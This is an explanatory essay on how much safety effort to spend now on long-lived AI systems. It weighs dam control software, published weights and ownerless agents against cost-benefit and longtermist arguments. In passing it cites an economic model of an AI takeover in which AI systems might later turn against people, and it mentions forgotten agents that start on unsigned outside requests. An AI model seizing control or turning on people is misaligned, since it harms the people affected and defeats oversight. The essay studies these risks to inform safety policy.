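# How much safety effort to spend now on AI systems that will outlast their developers

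## AI systems that outlast their makers, and the people they will affect

AI developers make most safety decisions while they are building a system. Some systems, called long-lived AI systems, will still be running or affecting events after their developers have stopped maintaining them or no longer exist. The developers have to decide how much effort to spend now on keeping these systems safe after that point.

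Suppose a team is writing software that opens and closes a dam's gates, using a trained model to forecast the river's flow. The dam's owner expects to run the software for sixty years, and the team will be there for the first ten. The team could deliver the software now, or it could spend another year and a few million dollars testing it against floods worse than any on record and building a way to work the gates by hand. If the extra work ever helps anyone, it will most likely be after the team has gone, and those helped will be people in the valley who had no say in the decision, many of them not yet born. How much of that work should the team do?

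### Four kinds of long-lived system

The dam software belongs to the most familiar kind, AI built into equipment and infrastructure that changes slowly. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) observe that models, prompts and software interfaces change within days or weeks, while the vehicles, medical devices and industrial machines around them may stay in service for decades. They take the earlier wave of internet-connected sensors and appliances as a warning. Firmware updates failed, security certificates expired, the servers behind the devices changed, and owners abandoned hardware in the field. *Enhancing Obsolescence Forecasting with Deep Generative Data Augmentation* (2025), a study with support from the manager of the French rail network, notes that large systems are planned to last several decades, but most of their components last for much less. *Machines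 that know they are aging* (2026) points out that repair may be difficult or impossible in orbit, on the seabed or inside a patient's body.

Published model weights last in another way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can roll back every copy after a public release, because people rehost the files or keep them on their own machines, and that a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward. A copy could sit unused on a disk for forty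 years and still work, provided someone has a machine that can read it.

Some AI agents keep running without an owner. An agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as moving data or sending messages, with little or no human direction. An everyday example is a company agent that everyone has forgotten. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180, yet they kept their credentials and connections. These are the security firm's own figures, and some agents run only once a quarter, so an idle agent is not always a forgotten one. Still, about a quarter of the idle agents would start up on an unsigned request from outside the organisation.

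In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an extreme case, in which agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain, earn money by trading and pay for their own computing. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent keeps running. If its money runs out, it stops until somebody adds more. Their proposed rules for inheriting these agents are fiction, dated 2035, but they cite a real precedent, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets and issue digital tokens to cover their costs. Some of those agents have already died out under market pressure. Hu and Fangting also grant that outsiders could put pressure on an ownerless agent, for instance by freezing its funds, so "unstoppable" is probably too strong a word.

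The remaining kind consists of AI systems meant to run institutions permanently. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* presents a fairly detailed thought experiment in which an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) enforces a constitution. The constitution's keepers would store copies of the AI's weights in several places and periodically reload the original system to check that later AI enforcers still held to their original goals.

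In practice, these cases differ in who can still change the system in year forty. The dam's owner can pay to change it. Nobody can change every copy of a published model. Someone could switch off the forgotten company agent if anyone knew it existed. The designers of the AI-run constitution want nobody to be able to change it.

An AI system is not dangerous just because it runs for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a long-running process may stay tightly constrained, while one brief action may have lasting consequences. Software that ran a dam for a single afternoon and opened the gates at the wrong moment could affect the valley below for generations. Long-lived systems therefore include those whose effects persist as well as those that keep operating.

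### What the team cannot know about the valley

The people affected by an AI system are all those whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it. Most people who live below a dam, for example, will never see the software that runs it. People alive in the system's fiftieth year cannot bargain with the team that built it or repay that team, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* treats this imbalance of power between the living and remote later generations as permanent. The team also may not know who these people will be, how many there will be, or what they will value.

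The team does not know who the valley's future residents will be, so it cannot ask for their consent or make a promise to any one of them. Its choice also helps determine who is born. A year's delay changes when the construction crews arrive, who takes a job in the town and who meets whom, and a child conceived at a different time, or by a different couple, is a different child. Even ordinary policies can have a large effect of this kind. The encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may have come from Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. Suppose the team takes the cheaper design, and fifty years later a flood ruins the home of a woman who would never have existed under the safer one. She would struggle to claim that the team made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, in which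 a choice that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people who later live with its results. Even a perfect forecast of the valley's population would not solve it, because the question is whether anyone has a complaint.

Harms are hard to add up when we don't know how many people will be affected. If the valley holds 200,000 people in year fifty instead of 2,000, a flood that kills the same share of them kills a hundred times as many. The valley's population also depends on present choices, since people may settle below a dam because they believe it is safe. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects, could reduce the number of future people to zero. Moral theories disagree on whether the lives that never happen as a result count as a loss.

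Even with a full list of future residents' names, the team would not know what trade-offs to build into the software, because it would not know what those residents will value. Today's owner wants electricity and dry streets, but residents in year fifty might care more about the fish, or want the river back. The encyclopedia adds a point about motive, that people are less likely to meet their obligations to others when they know neither who those others are nor what they prefer.

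This ignorance has limits, though. The team cannot know what people in the valley will want from their river, but it can be fairly sure that they will not want to drown. According to the encyclopedia, some predictions become more reliable as they reach further ahead, such as the prediction that a given policy will have changed, and a welfare right, such as a right to subsistence, does not depend on anyone knowing the individual who will have it.

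### What safety effort consists of

Safety effort is the money, research, delay, design limits and later upkeep that people accept to reduce the harm a system may do, and some of this effort must be made by a deadline.

Delay is the clearest case, since a team can postpone a release only before it happens. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate the model first and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

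Design limits restrict what a system can do. If a model's weights will be published, limits meant to last must also be built in before release. Tse and colleagues report that filtering hazardous material out of the training data is among the strongest defences available, because a later user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. The user can still supply the missing information while running the model. Limits that a developer adds after the main training are much weaker. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

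Safeguards are easier to add later to AI systems at dams. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government bodies, covers AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment. It recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, that the operator be able to disable AI features, and that a person stay involved where AI actively controls machinery. The dam's owner could add some of these safeguards in year twenty. This would be harder by then, because changes to equipment already in service can require recertification and leave a mixed fleet to maintain, as Morabito and Tatipamula warn.

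The gate software's forecasts will become less accurate as the river departs from the data behind the model, so someone has to keep checking and updating it after release. Upkeep also protects the design limits. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators' manual skills, and a hand control installed at the start will be useless forty years later if no one remembers how to use it. If the weights are published, the developer cannot see most of what people do with the model. Upkeep then depends on the websites that host the files and on society's general defences, such as screening by the companies that make DNA to order. People can strengthen those defences at any time.

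Research has no deadline either, but a discovery in year twenty helps an existing system only if someone can still alter that system. Money is the most flexible part, but the team can set up a fund for year-thirty inspections, and write the manual the inspectors will need, only before it disbands.

### Terms for weighing the effort

A **discount rate** is the yearly percentage by which one marks down a future cost or benefit to find its value today. At 3%, $1 million of flood damage 50 years from now is worth about $228,000 today ($1 million divided by 1.03 fifty times). Part of a rate may reflect economic growth or the return on investments. Philosophers dispute the part called pure time preference, which marks down well-being only because it comes later.

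The **expected value** of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If extra testing removes a 1% chance of that $1 million flood, the testing is worth $10,000 before discounting and about $2,280 after.

**Deep uncertainty** means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The 1% above is very hard to defend because it concerns a changed river, software that later engineers have half replaced, and a town that may no longer exist. Planners may instead look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

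**Lock-in** is a state in which later people can no longer change some values, rules or holders of power. Its opposite in a single system is correctability, which means that later people can inspect, change, replace or shut down the system. Lock-in can preserve good principles as well as bad ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI systems that would help build a successor only if the successor kept certain guarantees, and warns that the same technique could lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles.

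### Five answers to the team's question

If only the interests of people now alive count, the team should do as much as those people would pay for. Economists estimate this partly through the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If future people count equally, a drowning in year fifty matters as much as one next spring. Longtermism goes further and makes improving the far future a leading moral priority of our time. Those who start from justice ask what the team owes each person in the valley, regardless of the total benefits and harms. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people have rights that are less stringent than those of the living but should still be a key moral priority now. Planners who take deep uncertainty seriously look for a design that will do tolerably in most of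 the futures they can think of, rather than the best design, and they prefer one that somebody can still alter. Some would leave most of the work to later people, who will know more about the river, the software and their own wishes, so that the team can concentrate on the few things nobody can do after it has gone.

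## The case from the lives of people now alive

Most of the people the dam team's extra year of work would protect are not yet born, but some live in the valley today. Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on the safety of living people, for example on roads, on aircraft and in controlling pollution. Several economists and philosophers argue that the same method, counting only people now alive, justifies far more effort on AI safety than anyone now makes. If they are right, we can justify increasing that effort without first settling what we owe to future people.

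### What people pay for small cuts in risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do, such as how much extra employers pay for dangerous work or how much customers spend on smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

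The dam team can use this method to work out how much the extra year of testing must reduce the risk. If the year costs $5 million and a life is valued at $10 million, the testing must save at least half a life in expectation to justify its cost. With 2,000 people in the valley today, it does so if it lowers the chance of a flood that kills all of them by at least 1 in 4,000.

When a whole country is at risk, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify spending. A measure that lowers the chance of everyone's death by just 1 in 330 million saves one American life in expectation, so it is worth $10 million to Americans alone. Even someone who doubts most of what experts claim about AI catastrophes could find it hard to believe that the best use of $10 million would reduce the risk by less than that.

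### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) models this idea in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. Since nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, Jones relies more on the value of a statistical life, which he puts at $10 million. At that value, a person facing a 1% risk of death would pay $100,000 to eliminate it, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten or twenty years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

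In the model, a typical person divides an income between consumption and mitigation, meaning spending that lowers the risk of extinction. Extinction can strike once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person cares only about their own life, and should shift money from consumption to mitigation until the last dollar does equal good in either use. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

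s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. The risk is the probability of extinction, and the elasticity is the percentage by which that risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

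For a rough answer, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He multiplies 0.01 by the 1% risk and by 180 to get 1.8%. When s is this small, s/(1 − s) is almost equal to s, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income, and the country about 1.8% of GDP.

The fuller model lets the elasticity change as spending rises. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The value of a life is $7.5 million rather than $10 million, because the typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 by the time the risk arrives. The table gives the best level of spending in the March 2025 version, for the baseline and several cases that each change one assumption.

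| Case | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of life starts at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, but zero in 33.1%.

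The best spending is zero in runs where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar of mitigation costs more than it is worth. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. The product would fall to 0.6 if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% rather than 1%. Zero spending can therefore be the best choice even when the danger is serious, if nobody knows how to reduce it.

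### A problem with the size of the results

The model's numbers aren't quite consistent. At baseline, the typical person would pay 60% of one year's GDP per head to remove all the removable risk. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the person would be paying about four times what the safety is worth to them.

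The mismatch appears to come from the units. Jones counts the benefit of ten years of mitigation but compares the value of life with a single year of consumption, so nine years of the cost seem to be left out. When all ten years of cost are included, the test for zero spending gives about 0.3 at baseline rather than 3, and the best amount becomes zero. The rough formula's result also falls, from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year for ten years. Neither Jones nor Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on his chapter, discusses the discrepancy. She finds the chapter's core conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, almost indisputable.

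That conclusion may well hold even though the headline percentages look much too high, since even 0.18% of US GDP is about $56 billion a year. But recommended spending is now $56 billion under the rough formula and zero under the fuller model, because the two rest on different assumptions about how much good the first dollars do. With a fixed elasticity of 0.01, early money is extremely productive, because a 1% increase costs very little when spending is low. In the fuller model, the first billion dollars does about as much good as the hundredth. Whether living people should pay for much more AI safety therefore depends on how much good the next billion dollars would do, given what the world spends today.

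### What the world spends now

Nobody publishes an audited total of spending on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a web page of rough estimates, puts worldwide spending in 2025 at $700 million to $1.25 billion, with more than half of it inside the leading AI companies. That figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The company share includes training models on human feedback, which makes them safer but also better products. The individual budgets organisations have announced are far smaller. The research group FAR.AI secured just over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which several leading developers support jointly, is a little over $10 million.

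A billion dollars is about 0.003% of US GDP. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts Jones's suggested minimum of 1% at more than $310 billion a year, around three hundred times as much. Jones told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." The $56 billion from the reduced formula would still be more than fifty times the $1 billion figure.

At this low level of spending, an elasticity of 0.01 would easily justify spending more. Raising $1 billion by 1% costs $10 million. If that produced a relative reduction of 0.01% in a 1% extinction risk, it would save 330 American lives in expectation, worth $3.3 billion. The money would still be well spent if the elasticity were a hundred times lower. But under the fuller model's baseline, the same $10 million would save about a third of a life.

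### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of this kind. They ask whether a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would pass the tests that federal agencies already apply to other rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, chiefly the philosopher Toby Ord's, they put the chance that one of these three causes will produce such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%.

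Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the world's people, so a 0.1-point cut would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. They then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate in federal guidance to agencies, still leaves a benefit of $646 billion.

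About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. The benefits to them come to about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. The calculation is also cautious, because it leaves out everyone outside the United States and every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley also think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a value of life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

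The calculation is weaker as a case for AI safety in particular. Roughly $300 billion of the itemised costs would go on pandemics, including a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. That would have been a huge increase on the paper's figure for current spending on AI catastrophes, which is less than $100 million a year, but that figure rests on an estimate from 2020. By 2025 the worldwide total was already roughly $1 billion. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still conclude that the world's largest gap is in pandemic defence.

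### Growth, delay and the risk worth taking

A full accounting must also include what living people stand to gain from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no threat of extinction. With a takeover, AI systems make the main decisions, growth may reach 30% a year, and there is some chance that everyone dies. They ask how large a chance of extinction the planner would accept.

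The extinction risk the planner would accept depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under a fairly ordinary assumption about that rate, and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept at most about a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat more slowly, the limit rises to about 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer the more cautious assumption, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

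Jones found something similar in earlier work that bears on whether to slow AI down. People who are moderately averse to risk would accept no more than a 2% chance of extinction in return for faster growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even quite cautious people would accept a chance of about 25%. A person who cares only about staying alive has no reason to fear death from AI more than death from cancer.

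Safety effort includes delay as well as money, and the two affect people now alive quite differently. A billion dollars for research costs each American about $3. If a technology would cure a common cancer, delaying it by a year means that people die of that cancer who would have been saved. At the dam, a year's delay means that the valley's residents rely for another year on whatever controls the gates now. The delay does little harm if the old system is reliable, but if it is failing, the team may save more of today's residents by delivering early and testing afterwards.

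### Nobody has measured what the money buys

Each of these arguments for more spending needs an estimate of how much the spending lowers the risk, and so far the economists have relied on judgement for it. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call a low bar that the package plausibly clears. They may be right, but if only living Americans count, the package must lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even, so this cautious version of the case has little room for error.

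Jones reached his 1.8% in March 2025 with an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. In his slides from that July, he got the same 1.8% from an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Both sets of inputs are reasonable guesses, but the second assumes that money is ten times as effective. The slides end with a list of open questions, including what evidence there is that mitigation spending works.

The gap between the two analyses is larger still. At Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points from the same sum, more than twenty times as much. The estimates need not match, because they concern different threats and some ways of preventing pandemics are well understood. Still, a twentyfold difference is enough to turn a programme that is clearly worth funding into a waste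 of money.

The dam team can estimate how much its safety work helps by running the software against simulated floods, counting how often the gates fail, fixing the faults it finds and counting again. Developers can test most AI built into equipment in a similar way. The effect of safety work is hardest to measure for the extreme risks that make the national sums so large, because nobody can observe how often human extinction happens with and without a research programme.

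### What governments pay to stop asteroids

If people value protection from extinction as highly as the method implies, we might expect current government spending to reflect this. Chevalier looks at asteroids, which also threaten everybody and which space agencies are starting to learn to deflect. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

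Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid collision that would be fatal to all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost of $3 billion by a generous estimate. The government has therefore paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million value per life that Jones uses. Chevalier lists several adjustments to this rough calculation that would raise the implied value, such as counting continuing costs, but doubts they would raise it to Jones's figure.

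Public indifference doesn't seem to explain it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, whereas the analyses by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley value a catastrophe by adding those deaths up. Perhaps people can't judge tiny probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. Countries are also tempted to let others pay, because a deflected asteroid or a safer AI protects even those that contributed nothing. A car's airbag, by contrast, protects the buyer's own family. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back its own developers may lose business to one that doesn't.

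None of this shows that the low spending is right, since governments underspend on many things that citizens would gladly pay for. But the value of a statistical life is credible because it reflects what people actually pay, and the one comparable case suggests that they pay about a tenth as much, through their governments, when the danger is extinction. Shulman and Thornley see the failure to act as a collective action problem. They hope that people who care about the long run will do the campaigning that nobody else has a self-interested reason to do, and they point out that several nations could split the cost of measures too expensive for one.

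### Harm that begins after the living have gone

All of these calculations are for a disaster that happens soon. Jones uses a horizon of five to twenty years, and Shulman and Thornley use ten. Long-lived AI systems may do the most harm much later, and the case based on people now alive gets weaker the later the harm comes.

In Jones's figures, the benefit to people now alive shrinks the later the danger comes. He lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million when the danger is ten years away, because a 40-year-old who expected to live 40 more years will by then have only 30 left. By the same reasoning, the value is $5 million if the danger is twenty years away and zero if it is forty years away. A real population includes children, so the value falls more slowly, but almost nobody now alive will still be living in a century.

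If the catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley consider came in fifty years instead of ten, with the cost and the cut in risk unchanged, the benefit at a 7% discount rate would fall from $646 billion to about $43 billion, far below the cost of $400 billion. At 3% it would be about $290 billion, still below the cost. Their less cautious inputs would give about $2.5 trillion, but most of the years of life saved would belong to people who aren't alive today, whatever the discount rate.

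Growiec and Prettner find the same pattern, although their planner considers all future consumption, discounted, and not just that of people now alive. The planner who would accept a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction would accept a risk of about 1.24% if the AI turned against people fifty years after taking over. The planner would even accept certain extinction in return for rapid growth, if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

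This matters more for some kinds of system than for others. A published model could help someone build a weapon next month, so living people have a large stake in filtering its training data. The filtering also protects people who encounter a copy of the model in forty years. A hand control on the dam's gates is as useful in year fifty as in year five, as long as someone still knows how to use it. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that many of the best government policies for protecting humanity's long-run prospects also save enough lives soon to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They think the measures that fail the test would add comparatively little, because the best ones would already be in place.

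But some safety effort almost entirely benefits future people. The fund for inspecting the dam from year thirty onward does little for today's older residents. An AI-enforced constitution might treat everyone now alive very well but leave their great-grandchildren unable to change it. A cost-benefit analysis that counted only people now alive would leave out almost all of that harm.

### Paying for what the living care about

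Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save very few of the people alive today. They propose that governments fund such goods up to the amount that people alive today are willing to pay for them out of moral concern.

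Legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had already argued that cost-benefit analysis should include what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments, and US agencies have sometimes done this. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for goods for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges. In the valley, this approach might mean asking residents how much they would add to their water bills to have the gates inspected after they die.

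Shulman and Thornley want advocates of longtermism to try to raise that willingness by argument, and to press governments for no more than citizens will support. They think a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would demand sacrifices that no democracy would accept. They are fairly optimistic about persuasion. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

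However, survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and the $5 is an illustration, not a measured amount. The asteroid budget suggests that governments may spend well below what people say they want. The proposal also makes protection for later people depend on how the living feel about them. If the valley's residents would pay generously for their grandchildren and nothing for anyone after that, then under the proposal the team should spend nothing on later generations, even if a few thousand dollars more would prevent a flood in year ninety.

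## The case for counting future people equally

If the valley's residents would pay nothing to prevent a flood in year ninety, many philosophers would say they are making a moral mistake. These philosophers think a drowning in year ninety is as bad as one next spring, because the date of a death doesn't affect how much the person's life matters.

Derek Parfit illustrated one consequence of counting future people equally in a 1984 thought experiment, which David Thorstad retells in *High Risk, Low Reward*. One war kills 99% of humanity, and another kills everyone. The survivors of the first war would probably rebuild. Parfit thought the second war was far worse, even though it kills only slightly more people, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley borrow, reasons similarly about existential catastrophes.

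### The argument, and the premise that matters most for AI systems

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a demanding form of the view. They claim that in our most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, the best options overall are also close to the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the near future. By the far future they mean everything from about a hundred years on. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

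1. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some choices open to us now would predictably improve those people's lives, or make it likelier that they live at all, and the improvement would last.
4. We should compare choices by adding up their effects on everyone, weighting each effect by its probability.

If future people count equally, a small improvement in humanity's long-run prospects can outweigh a large sacrifice today. Greaves and MacAskill grant that the argument fails if well-being counts for even modestly less each year simply because it comes later.

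"The Case for Strong Longtermism" cautiously estimates that 100 trillion people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth for another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives a century. Its main estimate is a trillion trillion, which allows for the settlement of other star systems and for conscious digital minds. The expected number of future people depends mostly on the scenarios with the largest populations. A 50% chance that nobody follows us only halves it, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years raises the cautious figure about a hundredfold.

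For a long-lived AI system, though, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose an undiscovered fault gives the dam software a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a flood that kills all 2,000 people in the valley. That is 0.2 expected deaths a year, or 12 over sixty years. At $10 million a life, fixing the fault now is worth $120 million. But if a later engineer would have fixed it in year twenty anyway, fixing it now prevents only four expected deaths. The trillions of possible future people barely affect this calculation, since few of them will ever live below the dam. A flaw in an AI-enforced constitution could affect nearly all of them if nobody manages to correct it.

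### Adding up people nobody can name

The team can count the 12 people who would drown without knowing who they are. On this view, the non-identity problem isn't an obstacle either, because the team only has to compare two possible valleys, and the one with fewer drownings is better even if different people live in each. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If changing who is born cancelled our reasons to protect future people, governments would have little reason to act on most of the damage.

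Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with theories on which small benefits to many people do not always outweigh a large benefit to one. Safety research may improve each future person's prospects only slightly, while the same money spent on malaria nets could save a child's life.

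Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier barely changes any other person's prospects, yet the Briton may still have a duty to fight because the total stakes are so large. They concede that their examples do not involve passing over identified people whom one could have saved, which is the choice that troubles the objectors.

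### Preventing extinction or improving what follows

People who accept the argument can try to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, or try to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls these aims Surviving and Flourishing, and thinks the second has received too little attention.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as feasible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. They measure the room for improvement, and he thinks the strongest argument against his position is that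 people may be unable to achieve it.

Long-lasting flawed systems mostly fall under the second aim. An AI system enforcing a bad constitution might keep billions of people alive for centuries under rules they hate. A published model can fall under both aims, since someone might use it to make a pathogen that kills everyone or to defraud people for decades.

The second aim also depends on fewer controversial assumptions about population. On some moral theories, extinction is not bad for the people who would otherwise have been born, because they never exist to lose anything. But if a large population will exist in any case, then on nearly every theory it is better for those people to live well. Greaves and MacAskill note that even someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness has a reason to improve it.

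### What a hundred dollars might buy

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate how many future lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would save if spent on reducing each of three risks.

| Expected number of future people | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
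| 100 trillion | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| A billion billion | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| A trillion trillion | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious population figure in the top row, only AI safety beats bednets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. This is modest, since the median AI researcher in a survey they cite put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 5%. They also assume, as a matter of judgement, that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that the spending would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points.

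They also consider much lower estimates, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a billion dollars of safety spending that prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes. On the cautious population figure, $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination unreasonable. A 0.001% chance of catastrophe does look too low, but nobody has measured what safety spending achieves, so the pessimistic estimate of its effect is harder to dismiss. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and a billion dollars still prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes, $100 saves 0.1 lives. That is four times as many as bednets save, though far fewer than the estimates lower in the table.

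### Telling good effects from bad

One worry is that any choice has distant effects nobody can foresee, so the calculation may be hopeless. Hilary Greaves separates two versions of this worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). She calls the first simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator a century later, but so might leaving her on the kerb. Neither possibility is more plausible than the other, so we can give them equal probability and ignore both.

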